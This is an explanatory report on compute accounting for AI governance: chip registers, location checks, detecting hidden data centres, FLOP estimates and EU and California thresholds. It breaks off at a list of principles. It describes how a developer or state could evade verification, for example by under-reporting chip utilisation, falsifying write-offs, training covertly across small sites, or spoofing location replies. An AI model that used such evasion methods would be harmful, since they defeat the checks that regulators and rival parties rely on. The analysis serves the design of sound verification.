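# Compute accounting: metering, logging and auditing the resources used to build and run AI systems

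## What compute accounting checks, and the terms it uses

Compute accounting means recording what an AI developer's chips did over a period, in enough detail for an outsider to check that the reported uses add up to what the chips could have done. "Compute" is the processing that AI chips do, and the largest developers run tens of thousands of these chips in data centres. As in stock-taking, the method is to start from a known quantity, list where it went, and ask about the remainder. Inspectors of nuclear material use a version of this method.

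Suppose a developer announces that it uses no more than a fifth of its chips to make stronger models, and that the rest serve customers, run safety research or stand idle. A competitor that has promised the same restraint wants to know whether this is true, but a visitor to the server halls could not tell. The example follows a proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). The paper sketches a company that uses 66% of its compute for "capabilities" work, meaning the experiments, data generation and training that make models more able. Under the plan, the company would cut that share to 20% and use most of the freed chips to serve paying customers.

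Such claims came to matter in 2026 because people inside the leading AI companies began to ask for a slower pace. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). This open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories thought that AI might soon automate AI research, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within days, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large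 AI companies had backed his call. If each company will slow down only as long as its rivals do, each needs a way to see how the others are using their chips.

### The basic identity

Compute accounting always involves a prover and a verifier. The prover, which may be a developer, a cloud company or a state, has to show what its chips did. The verifier, which may be an auditor, a regulator or another state, checks the prover's claims.

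They count in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, whether busy or idle. Most large fleets mix several kinds of chip, so the accounts convert them all into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. The example in this report is an invented fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents, observed over 14 days, which is also the reporting period that Dean and Larsen suggest. It has 100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million chip-hours to account for, and they divide as follows:

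chip-hours available = declared workloads + idle time + unexplained share

A workload is one identifiable job. It may be a training run, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix how the model responds). It may be inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs, or it may be a small experiment. A declared workload earns its place in the accounts only when the verifier has grounds to believe the declaration, and the same goes for idle time, since "idle" is a convenient label for chips that were secretly busy. Whatever fails the check goes into the unexplained share. After an audit, the example fleet might look like this:

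| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Work on stronger models | 6.4 | 19.0% |
| Serving customers | 18.5 | 55.1% |
| Safety research and monitoring | 5.0 | 14.9% |
| Idle time | 2.4 | 7.1% |
| Unexplained | 1.3 | 3.9% |
| Total | 33.6 | 100% |

At 19.0%, the developer seems to have kept its promise. But the verifier does not know what the 1.3 million unexplained chip-hours were used for. If all of them went into stronger models, the true figure is 7.7 million out of 33.6 million, or 22.9%. So the share is between 19.0% and 22.9%, a range that includes the promised limit of 20%. To confirm the promise, the verifier would have to reduce the unexplained chip-hours to 0.32 million, just under 1% of the fleet. Or the developer could leave itself more room and declare 16%.

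The remainder is also large in absolute terms, equal to about 3,900 chips running around the clock for the fortnight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for "large-scale" use at thousands of chips over several months. A gap this size would reach that threshold if it recurred every fortnight for several months.

This holds only for chips on the list. If the developer ran another 10,000 chips at an undisclosed site, all on stronger models, the share would be at least 26%, but the table would not change. Baker and colleagues therefore split verification into three tasks: confirming that the declared uses were what the prover said, that they account for the known data centres, and that no hidden data centres exist. Compute accounting in the narrow sense is the second task, and its results are reliable only if the other two are also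 done reliably.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOP is the usual measure of how much computing a model took. Chip-hours measure the available capacity rather than the work done with it, so a slow job and a fast one can use the same number of chip-hours but differ widely in FLOP.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the content from it. A prover can therefore make a commitment to a record by handing over its hash now and keeping the record itself. For example, a developer might give an auditor the hash of its log every night. If the auditor asks for the log of day nine a month later, it can compute the hash again and check that the two match. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a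 scheme based on commitments, in which the verifier holds only signed hashes and later challenges the prover to open a few randomly chosen records in a secure environment. A commitment prevents the prover from changing a record undetected, but it doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when the developer wrote it.

### Why count chips

Compute is easier to monitor than the code, data and research ideas that an AI system also depends on, which copy easily and leave little trace. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons for this. Large-scale development needs big data centres, which are hard to miss. Chips are physical, so a government can control who gets them, and their speed, memory and connections can all be measured. Only a small number of companies hold the computing power for frontier AI, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90%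 of the most advanced AI chips. By contrast, the Board says, nobody can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings to an outside party.

The argument is strong for capacity and weaker for use. A verifier can use shipments, serial numbers and floor space to check that a company has 100,000 chips. To check that 19,000 of them were used to work on stronger models, the verifier has to examine the code and data that ran on them, which are hard to monitor. Concentration also helps less than it first appears, because the owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates the compute that five of the largest developers use, notes that some of them mainly rent capacity from other companies. The Board itself warns that a developer could rent chips in another jurisdiction to get around checks tied to a chip's location.

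### Claims that the accounts could support

The simplest claim is that a model took fewer than a given number of FLOP to train. A claim about a share of the fleet, as in the opening case, is harder to check because somebody has to sort the workloads into kinds. The share can also be a minimum. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, and that they publish the research results and, with some exceptions, the code. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities. A minimum helps the verifier because unexplained hours do not count towards it, which gives the prover a reason to explain them.

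A prover might also claim that no training takes place at a certain site. But inference can produce training data. A company could have a model generate data at the "inference-only" site and train on it elsewhere, or it could train on its customers' conversations. Dean and Larsen address the second case by counting customer traffic as capabilities work if the company later trains on it.

The most demanding claim is that only approved models run. Checking it requires accounts that identify the model behind every workload. Even then, an approved model may be doing something forbidden, which Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the hardest violation to catch. Cankaya doubts that aggregates such as total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, can expose covert development at all, and wants evidence that uniquely identifies each pass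 of data through a model.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any rule short of switching the chips off requires audited totals, because a cheater can otherwise move the forbidden work to chips that nobody monitors. Even a rule that doesn't mention compute, such as one requiring a company to wait some months before using a model internally, fails this way without audited totals. Totals are necessary for nearly every rule but not enough for the stricter ones. Baker and colleagues caution that, for all these rules, a verifier may prove that a model took fewer than X operations without showing that this number has anything to do with the danger.

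### The covert adversary

Checking every workload in a fleet of this size would cost a great deal and expose a great many secrets. Random checks can do much of the work if the cheater is of a particular kind, which the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell named the covert adversary: one who will cheat if it can do so unnoticed and who loses by being noticed. In the form Cankaya gives it, cheating does not pay when

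probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

A covert attacker has to stay hidden every time, unlike an open attacker, who can try again after each failure. The verifier therefore needs to find only one instance of covert activity.

Suppose an auditor randomly draws 30 jobs from those the developer has labelled as something other than capabilities work, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours. (Dean and Larsen suggest about this number of randomly chosen project descriptions for each public report.) If 5% of the chip-hours in that pool are falsely labelled, the chance of drawing at least one falsely labelled job is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the developer mislabels the same share in the next fortnight and the auditor draws another 30 jobs, the chance over both periods is about 95%. Without weighting by chip-hours, the draw could easily miss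 a single huge mislabelled job among thousands of tiny experiments. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a false label on sight, which is hard to do with research code.

The deterrent can weaken in other ways. Cankaya points out that a cheater can rehearse on a private replica of the monitoring system and use the method on the real system only once it works reliably. Faults also weaken the deterrent. A mismatched hash may mean fraud, a software bug or a stray bit flip, and a prover who can plausibly blame the equipment has less to fear from detection. But a verifier who treats every bug as a violation will soon cause the agreement to collapse. The model also assumes that the party wants to stay in the agreement. If it expects cheating to bring a decisive lead over a rival, the gain may be too large for any realistic penalty to outweigh.

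### Three settings

How good the checks must be depends on who might cheat and with what means.

With voluntary disclosure, the company decides what to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included figures on how the company allocates compute. Anthropic put safety work at about 6% of its AI research and development compute for the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is a share of research compute, not of the whole fleet, so it would not settle a claim like the one in the opening case. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, working inside the company with access like that of its own risk staff. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making commitments verifiable, and his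 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says Anthropic had begun working with them by November. Voluntary schemes lack a serious penalty for being caught in a false report. Dean and Larsen would add one by moving the reports into documents where false statements are punishable, first the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers and later financial filings.

Under domestic regulation, a government can penalise companies, demand access and protect employees who speak up. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors with extensive access inside the companies should be enough in this setting, and that if penalties are harsh, staff interviews and whistleblower protection alone might be enough. This seems right for domestic regulation. A company that wanted to falsify its accounts would need many engineers to keep quiet, and few companies would physically tamper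 with their own data centres while a government that could prosecute them was watching.

Most of those supports are missing between rival states. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies act together, control the buildings and the guards, and have some of the best hackers in the world. The staff may willingly take part in the deception, and there may be data centres that no inspector knows about. The verifier is also a threat, since a foreign inspectorate would have reason to steal the model weights, so the checks have to work without revealing what they examine. This explains the interest in tools that neither side has to take on trust, such as power meters, devices that copy the traffic between chips, and snapshots taken inside the chip itself. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification,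 but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested. When the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for checks built into the hardware, the optimists said that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimists said that it could not be done.

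## Counting the chips and finding undeclared ones

Undeclared chips never show up in the accounts, and a very small number could break the promise in the example. Even if the auditor had traced every chip-hour on the list, about 1,200 undeclared chips, little more than 1% of the fleet, would push the share from 19% to just over 20% if they all worked on stronger models. The inventory therefore has to come first and be accurate.

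A verifier can track each chip from the factory onwards, or search for the buildings where chips might be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for relying mainly on the first method. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips. Data centres in different places may also come to work together as one, so finding a single building would reveal little about the size of the whole system. Scher and Thiergart would still search for sites, but as a backup.

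### The register

Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure that needs no new technology. Operators report which chips they own and where they keep them. A central regulator enters the chips in a register and updates it at each sale, and inspectors visit the sites to check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart thought the register could be ready in under a year. In November 2024, they knew of no central tracking anywhere. Most of the necessary records exist, but different parties hold them.

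A chip's first record is the serial number it gets at manufacture. TSMC makes most of the chips and dominates the packaging step that joins each one to its memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking every new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, so memory shipments could serve as a second count. Today these manufacturers and the chip designers, such as Nvidia, hold the production records.

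The designer knows the first buyer of its chips, which may be a server maker or a cloud company, but only the two parties may have a record of later transfers. Governments have records of exports that need a licence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Within the US, an executive order of October 2023 told cloud providers to report clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

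The best public substitute for a register comes from the research group Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. But the sites Epoch has identified house only 15% of the chips. A more thorough search would locate more, since Epoch looked only for large sites, but it is still much easier to learn who bought a chip than where it is.

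Failed and scrapped chips are the easiest entries to abuse, because a chip that the operator has written off may still work. An auditor can check write-offs against the operator's maintenance records and, for chips under warranty, the manufacturer's records of returns. Suppose the example developer writes off 3% of its chips a year, or 3,000. If every write-off were false, it would have 1,200 undeclared working chips in about five months. An auditor can prevent this by having the operator keep written-off chips until somebody has checked their serial numbers and watched their destruction.

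Inspectors need two kinds of physical spot check. To find out whether chips have left the building, they draw serial numbers from the register and look for each chip. If 1% of the listed chips are gone, a random draw of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To find unlisted chips, they have to pick machines at random on the floor and look them up in the register. Chips can also move between visits. Where that is a serious worry, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and guarded perimeters, and cite nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent for such shared monitoring.

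### Checking where a chip is

Location verification can check the register without a visit. In the timing method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its circuits and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a signed reply that arrives over fibre after one millisecond comes from at most 100 km away. This maximum distance defines a circle around the server, and with several servers, the chip must be where their circles overlap.

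A delay along the way can only enlarge the circle in which the chip could be, so an evader can make a chip seem farther from a server than it is, but not nearer, as long as the chip's key is safe. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device near the server answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state, and in 2024 they expected secure replacements to take at least two years.

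The method is also coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That distance adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip. The method can help show that a chip is still in Singapore, say, but it can't reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres or show who is renting the chip. For an inventory, a chip that stops responding matters as much as one that responds from the wrong place. It may have failed, or its owner may have unplugged it or moved it to a site with no outside connection. The verifier should check the scrap records for each unresponsive chip or send somebody to find it.

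As of 4 December 2026, no US statute in force required chips to report their location. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, company attestations or timing signals as proof of location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them.

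Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the Chip Security Act and two related bills needed to be added to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal, the Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Even if the Act passes, it would not count the example fleet if those chips are in the United States.

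Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, estimates a chip's location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers could at first choose whether to use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the US, meaning companies whose business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. The announcement gave no start date, as Voltgrid News points out, and the signed reports the software relies on work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would exclude the H100. Nvidia also continues to visit customers'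 sites after delivery.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in the Senate on 3 December that computers containing the company's chips were reaching China illegally. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) that the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. If the whole sum went on servers, at an assumed $40,000 per chip, the case would involve about 60,000 chips.

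Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips of every kind. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch did not trace to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. A chip can remain untraced for innocent reasons, for example because it belongs to a small company that never publishes its purchases.

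### Finding sites from outside

Chips without a known owner still need a building, electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examine how reliable each kind of evidence remains as a site gets smaller. They assume about 1 kW of power per H100-equivalent.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else such power use or cooling is common |
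|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Millions of mid-size commercial customers |

Satellite images work well at the top of this range because the cooling towers are visible. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no such towers, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

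An image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 shows the same drop. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Satellites don't need the other country's permission, whereas aircraft and drones need access to its airspace.

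Electricity records can help identify a data centre whatever the building looks like. A data centre draws a high, flat load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. However, the utility has to cooperate, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in its records. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. Small training runs also draw too little power to stand out. Training the open language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW.

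The number of candidate sites matters as much as the quality of the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which an agency could examine one at a time. The estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 for those above 0.1 MW, and it covers only buildings known to be data centres. An agency can shorten the list by combining methods, since a building that looks ordinary from above may draw an unusual amount of power. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can then confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but only from nearby.

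Much of the remaining evidence comes from building permits, company documents, sales records, informants and whistleblowers, which can reveal a site even if nobody recognises it from outside. This evidence is also scarcer for smaller sites, because they employ fewer people and produce fewer documents.

### From megawatts to chips

Suppose the example developer declares 15,000 H100s at one of its sites, and the utility's records show a steady draw of 30 MW. To turn megawatts into chips, the auditor has to assume how much power goes to cooling and electrical losses, how much of the rest feeds AI servers, and how much each H100-equivalent uses, including its share of the server and the network. The values below are illustrative.

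| Assumption | Fewest chips | Most chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total site power for each watt that reaches the computers | 1.5 W | 1.1 W |
| Share of computer power that feeds AI servers | 70% | 95% |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.4 kW | 0.7 kW |
| H100-equivalents at the site | 10,000 | 37,000 |

In the first column, 30 MW divided by 1.5 leaves 20 MW for computers. Of this, 70%, or 14 MW, feeds AI servers, enough for 10,000 chips at 1.4 kW each. The lower power figure in the second column represents newer chips that do more work per watt. Both columns assume the chips are always busy. Idle chips use less power, so a site with many idle chips could hold more than the calculation suggests.

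The declared 15,000 is within the range, but the rule of thumb of 1 kW per chip would give 30,000, which is also within it, towards the upper end. At this stage, the meter reading can therefore be used to detect only a grossly false declaration.

One visit would narrow the range considerably. Suppose the inspector confirms that the chips are H100s using 1.2 to 1.4 kW each, that the site draws 1.2 watts for each watt reaching the computers, and that AI servers take 90% of the computer power. The AI servers then use 22.5 MW, enough for 16,000 to 19,000 chips. The declaration is therefore at least 1,000 chips too low, and the developer has to explain where the extra power goes. Electric current sensors on individual chips can refine such estimates further.

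### Small and scattered sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately conceals them, and much harder to find below that. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They think searching for buildings may be effective if the sites of concern hold more than 50,000 chips, but that even then it is less robust than tracking chips.

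This is not good enough for the promise in the example, because the 1,200 chips that would break it need little more than 1 MW and the kind of cooling found on a hospital roof. A developer could instead leave room for a hidden site at the limit of detection. To stay under 20% even with 10,000 undeclared chips working on stronger models, it would have to declare a share of no more than 12%, before allowing for any unexplained share. Few companies would accept such a margin, so in practice an auditor at a single company has to rely on invoices, delivery records and cloud contracts to show that the list is complete.

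Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, three of which set a processing speed above which a cluster would need a license or monitoring. Those speeds correspond to 16, about 100 and about 1,000 H100s. All three are far below the cluster size that satellites can reliably detect, so enforcement would depend mostly on the chip register and on informants.

The lowest of these thresholds comes from an agreement that MIRI researchers proposed in 2025, under which states would register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines how someone could evade that rule through distributed training, in which many small sites each process part of the training data and combine their results over ordinary network connections. The agreement already forbade such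 training, but each site could be too small to need registering, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

MIRI's researcher reviewed the literature on distributed training and built a simulator to estimate how well it would work at larger scales. The institute then added a second limit: a cluster must also register if it has more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit is stricter than the original for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. For example, it would allow a site only 16 chips with an H100's memory and a quarter of its speed, while the original limit would allow 64. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Both figures depend on a simulation that extrapolates to scales nobody has tried.

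The other replies depend on the number of sites. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and the agreement would protect and reward technicians who reported it. If each of 500 technicians had an independent 1% chance of reporting the network, the chance that none of them would is less than 1%. But in a state programme with hand-picked staff and harsh penalties, each technician would be much less likely to report it, and their decisions would not be independent.

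Challenge inspections would let the United States or China demand to see a site they suspect, or pick sites at random. Network evidence from one site could then lead inspectors to others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from watching a data centre's outside connection when all the training happens there, because most of the traffic between chips stays inside the building. Distributed training has to send some of that traffic over outside lines. MIRI concedes that an evader can disguise it, but an inspection of one site might still uncover its links to the rest.

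MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret. That judgment depends heavily on the first step in its plan, in which the parties locate a very large percentage of existing chips when the agreement begins. A network of 20,000 sites with 16 chips each would use 320,000 chips, about a third of the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. If the register brought that remainder below 320,000, it would be too small to supply a network of this size.

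## Measuring how much computing a model took

With a complete register, a verifier knows how many chip-hours a developer had. But many rules limit, or depend on, the computing used for a single model. One standard method estimates that total from the model's size and training data, and the other from the chips that ran the job. Because the two methods use different information, each can be used to check the other.

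### Estimating from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most of them, a simple formula gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter, or weight, by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. These two operations take 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the weights to reduce the error. This takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how much each weight contributed to the error, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

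"Mixture-of-experts" models use only part of their parameters for each token, so only the active parameters go into the formula. A model with 2 trillion parameters, 400 billion of them active, takes about as much computing per token as an ordinary model with 400 billion. If its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula omits the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, which takes more computing as texts get longer. The omission usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the detailed calculation gives about 6% more. A model trained mostly on very long texts would need the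 detailed calculation.

### Estimating from the hardware

The second formula needs no information about the model:

FLOP = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The peak speed is on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the workload achieves. It is typically 20% to 60% in language model training, because chips spend time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations.

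An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, one chip-hour yields 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run above needs about 67 million chip-hours. The example fleet provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so it could finish the run in 28 days if it did nothing else. The run would take nearly five months on the 19% of the fleet that the developer declares for work on stronger models.

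### When the estimates disagree

Suppose the developer's records show 90 million chip-hours for this run instead of 67 million. At 40% utilisation, that is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 35% more than the model formula gives. Utilisation may really have been 30%, the developer may have trained on 54 trillion tokens rather than 40 trillion, or 23 million chip-hours may have gone to a different job. If the records showed too few chip-hours, the auditor would suspect that the developer had used unlisted chips or exaggerated the size of its training set.

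Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a gap of 35% proves little by itself. They recommend that developers report both estimates, and that regulators use the geometric mean and look more closely when the gap is large. They concede that this comparison cannot detect fraud if the developer supplies all the figures.

A developer could hide computing by under-reporting utilisation. If it achieves 40% but reports 30%, the run appears to need 89 million chip-hours, 22 million more than it actually used. The two estimates would then agree exactly, and the developer could use the extra chip-hours for another 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work. A reported 30% would not look suspicious, since it is well within the normal range. Counters inside the chip that record the operations it performs would make this harder.

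The number format also affects the estimate. Chips can typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but less precisely. In 8-bit format and at the same utilisation, the example run would need only 33 million chip-hours. An auditor who wrongly assumed 16-bit training would miss half the FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format if jobs in different formats share a chip. This may overstate the total but is unlikely to understate it.

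### Converting other chips into H100-equivalents

The usual way to convert a chip into H100-equivalents is to divide its peak arithmetic speed by the H100's. This works reasonably well for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the main limit. It works less well for inference, because a model generates its answers one token at a time and the chip has to read the active weights from memory for each token. Serving many users at once spreads each read across them, but memory speed is still often the limit.

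Nvidia designed the H20 for China under US export controls. It has about 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed but 1.2 times its memory speed, so 10,000 H20s are equivalent to 1,500 H100s for training and up to 12,000 for inference.

The choice of conversion rate can determine whether a developer has kept its promise. Suppose 12,000 of the example fleet's 100,000 H100-equivalents are 10,000 H20s serving customers, converted at the inference rate. At the training rate, the fleet's total falls to 89,500 H100-equivalents, and the share for stronger models rises from 19% to just over 21%. The parties should therefore fix the rates in advance, and the register should list the actual chips so an auditor can redo the conversion.

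### The legal thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the two main compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

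The developer must estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If it expects to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. Otherwise it must keep monitoring the total. Any method is acceptable if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. All operations count equally, whatever their number format.

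The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same figure for its reporting rules.

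The example run is almost ten times the EU threshold but 4% below California's. With an error as large as the EU tolerates, the estimate could fall on either side of California's threshold, and a little more training could push the run over it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run. If the example developer did the same, its total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above California's threshold.

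### What counts towards the total

Before applying either formula, someone has to decide which work to count towards the model's compute. Developers run many experiments and discard some of the results. They may also generate synthetic data with one model to train another, or use distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count nearly all of this, more than either the Commission or Erben and colleagues would.

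| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | No, if only people learn from them | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including rejected samples | Only if the data depends on the model in training | Yes |
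| Training a teacher model | No | Usually not | Yes, unless it is another developer's open model |
| Training earlier models whose weights the new one reuses | Yes | Yes, but sometimes only the largest | Yes, unless they are another developer's open models |

The Commission's column applies to the 10²⁵ threshold. For the 10²³ threshold, it counts only the computing that directly updates the weights.

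A model's compute total depends on whether the rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose 2 trillion of the 40 trillion training tokens came from a model of the same size, and the developer kept one sample in ten, so it generated 20 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter, so this adds 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's rule would include it, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if the data could also train other models, because the data's value does not depend on this model.

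In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer trains it on the attempts that score well. The attempts can use most of the compute. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, generating one move in a practice game took about 540 times as many FLOP as training on it. Erben and colleagues therefore count the compute used for both the attempts and the training.

Erben and colleagues are more lenient than the Commission about reused weights. If a developer built a mixture-of-experts model from ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, their rule would count only the largest, giving 10²⁵ FLOP, while the Commission's rule would give 10²⁶. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit their rule to hide FLOP, but they had seen no evidence of this.

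Casper and colleagues set out seven principles:

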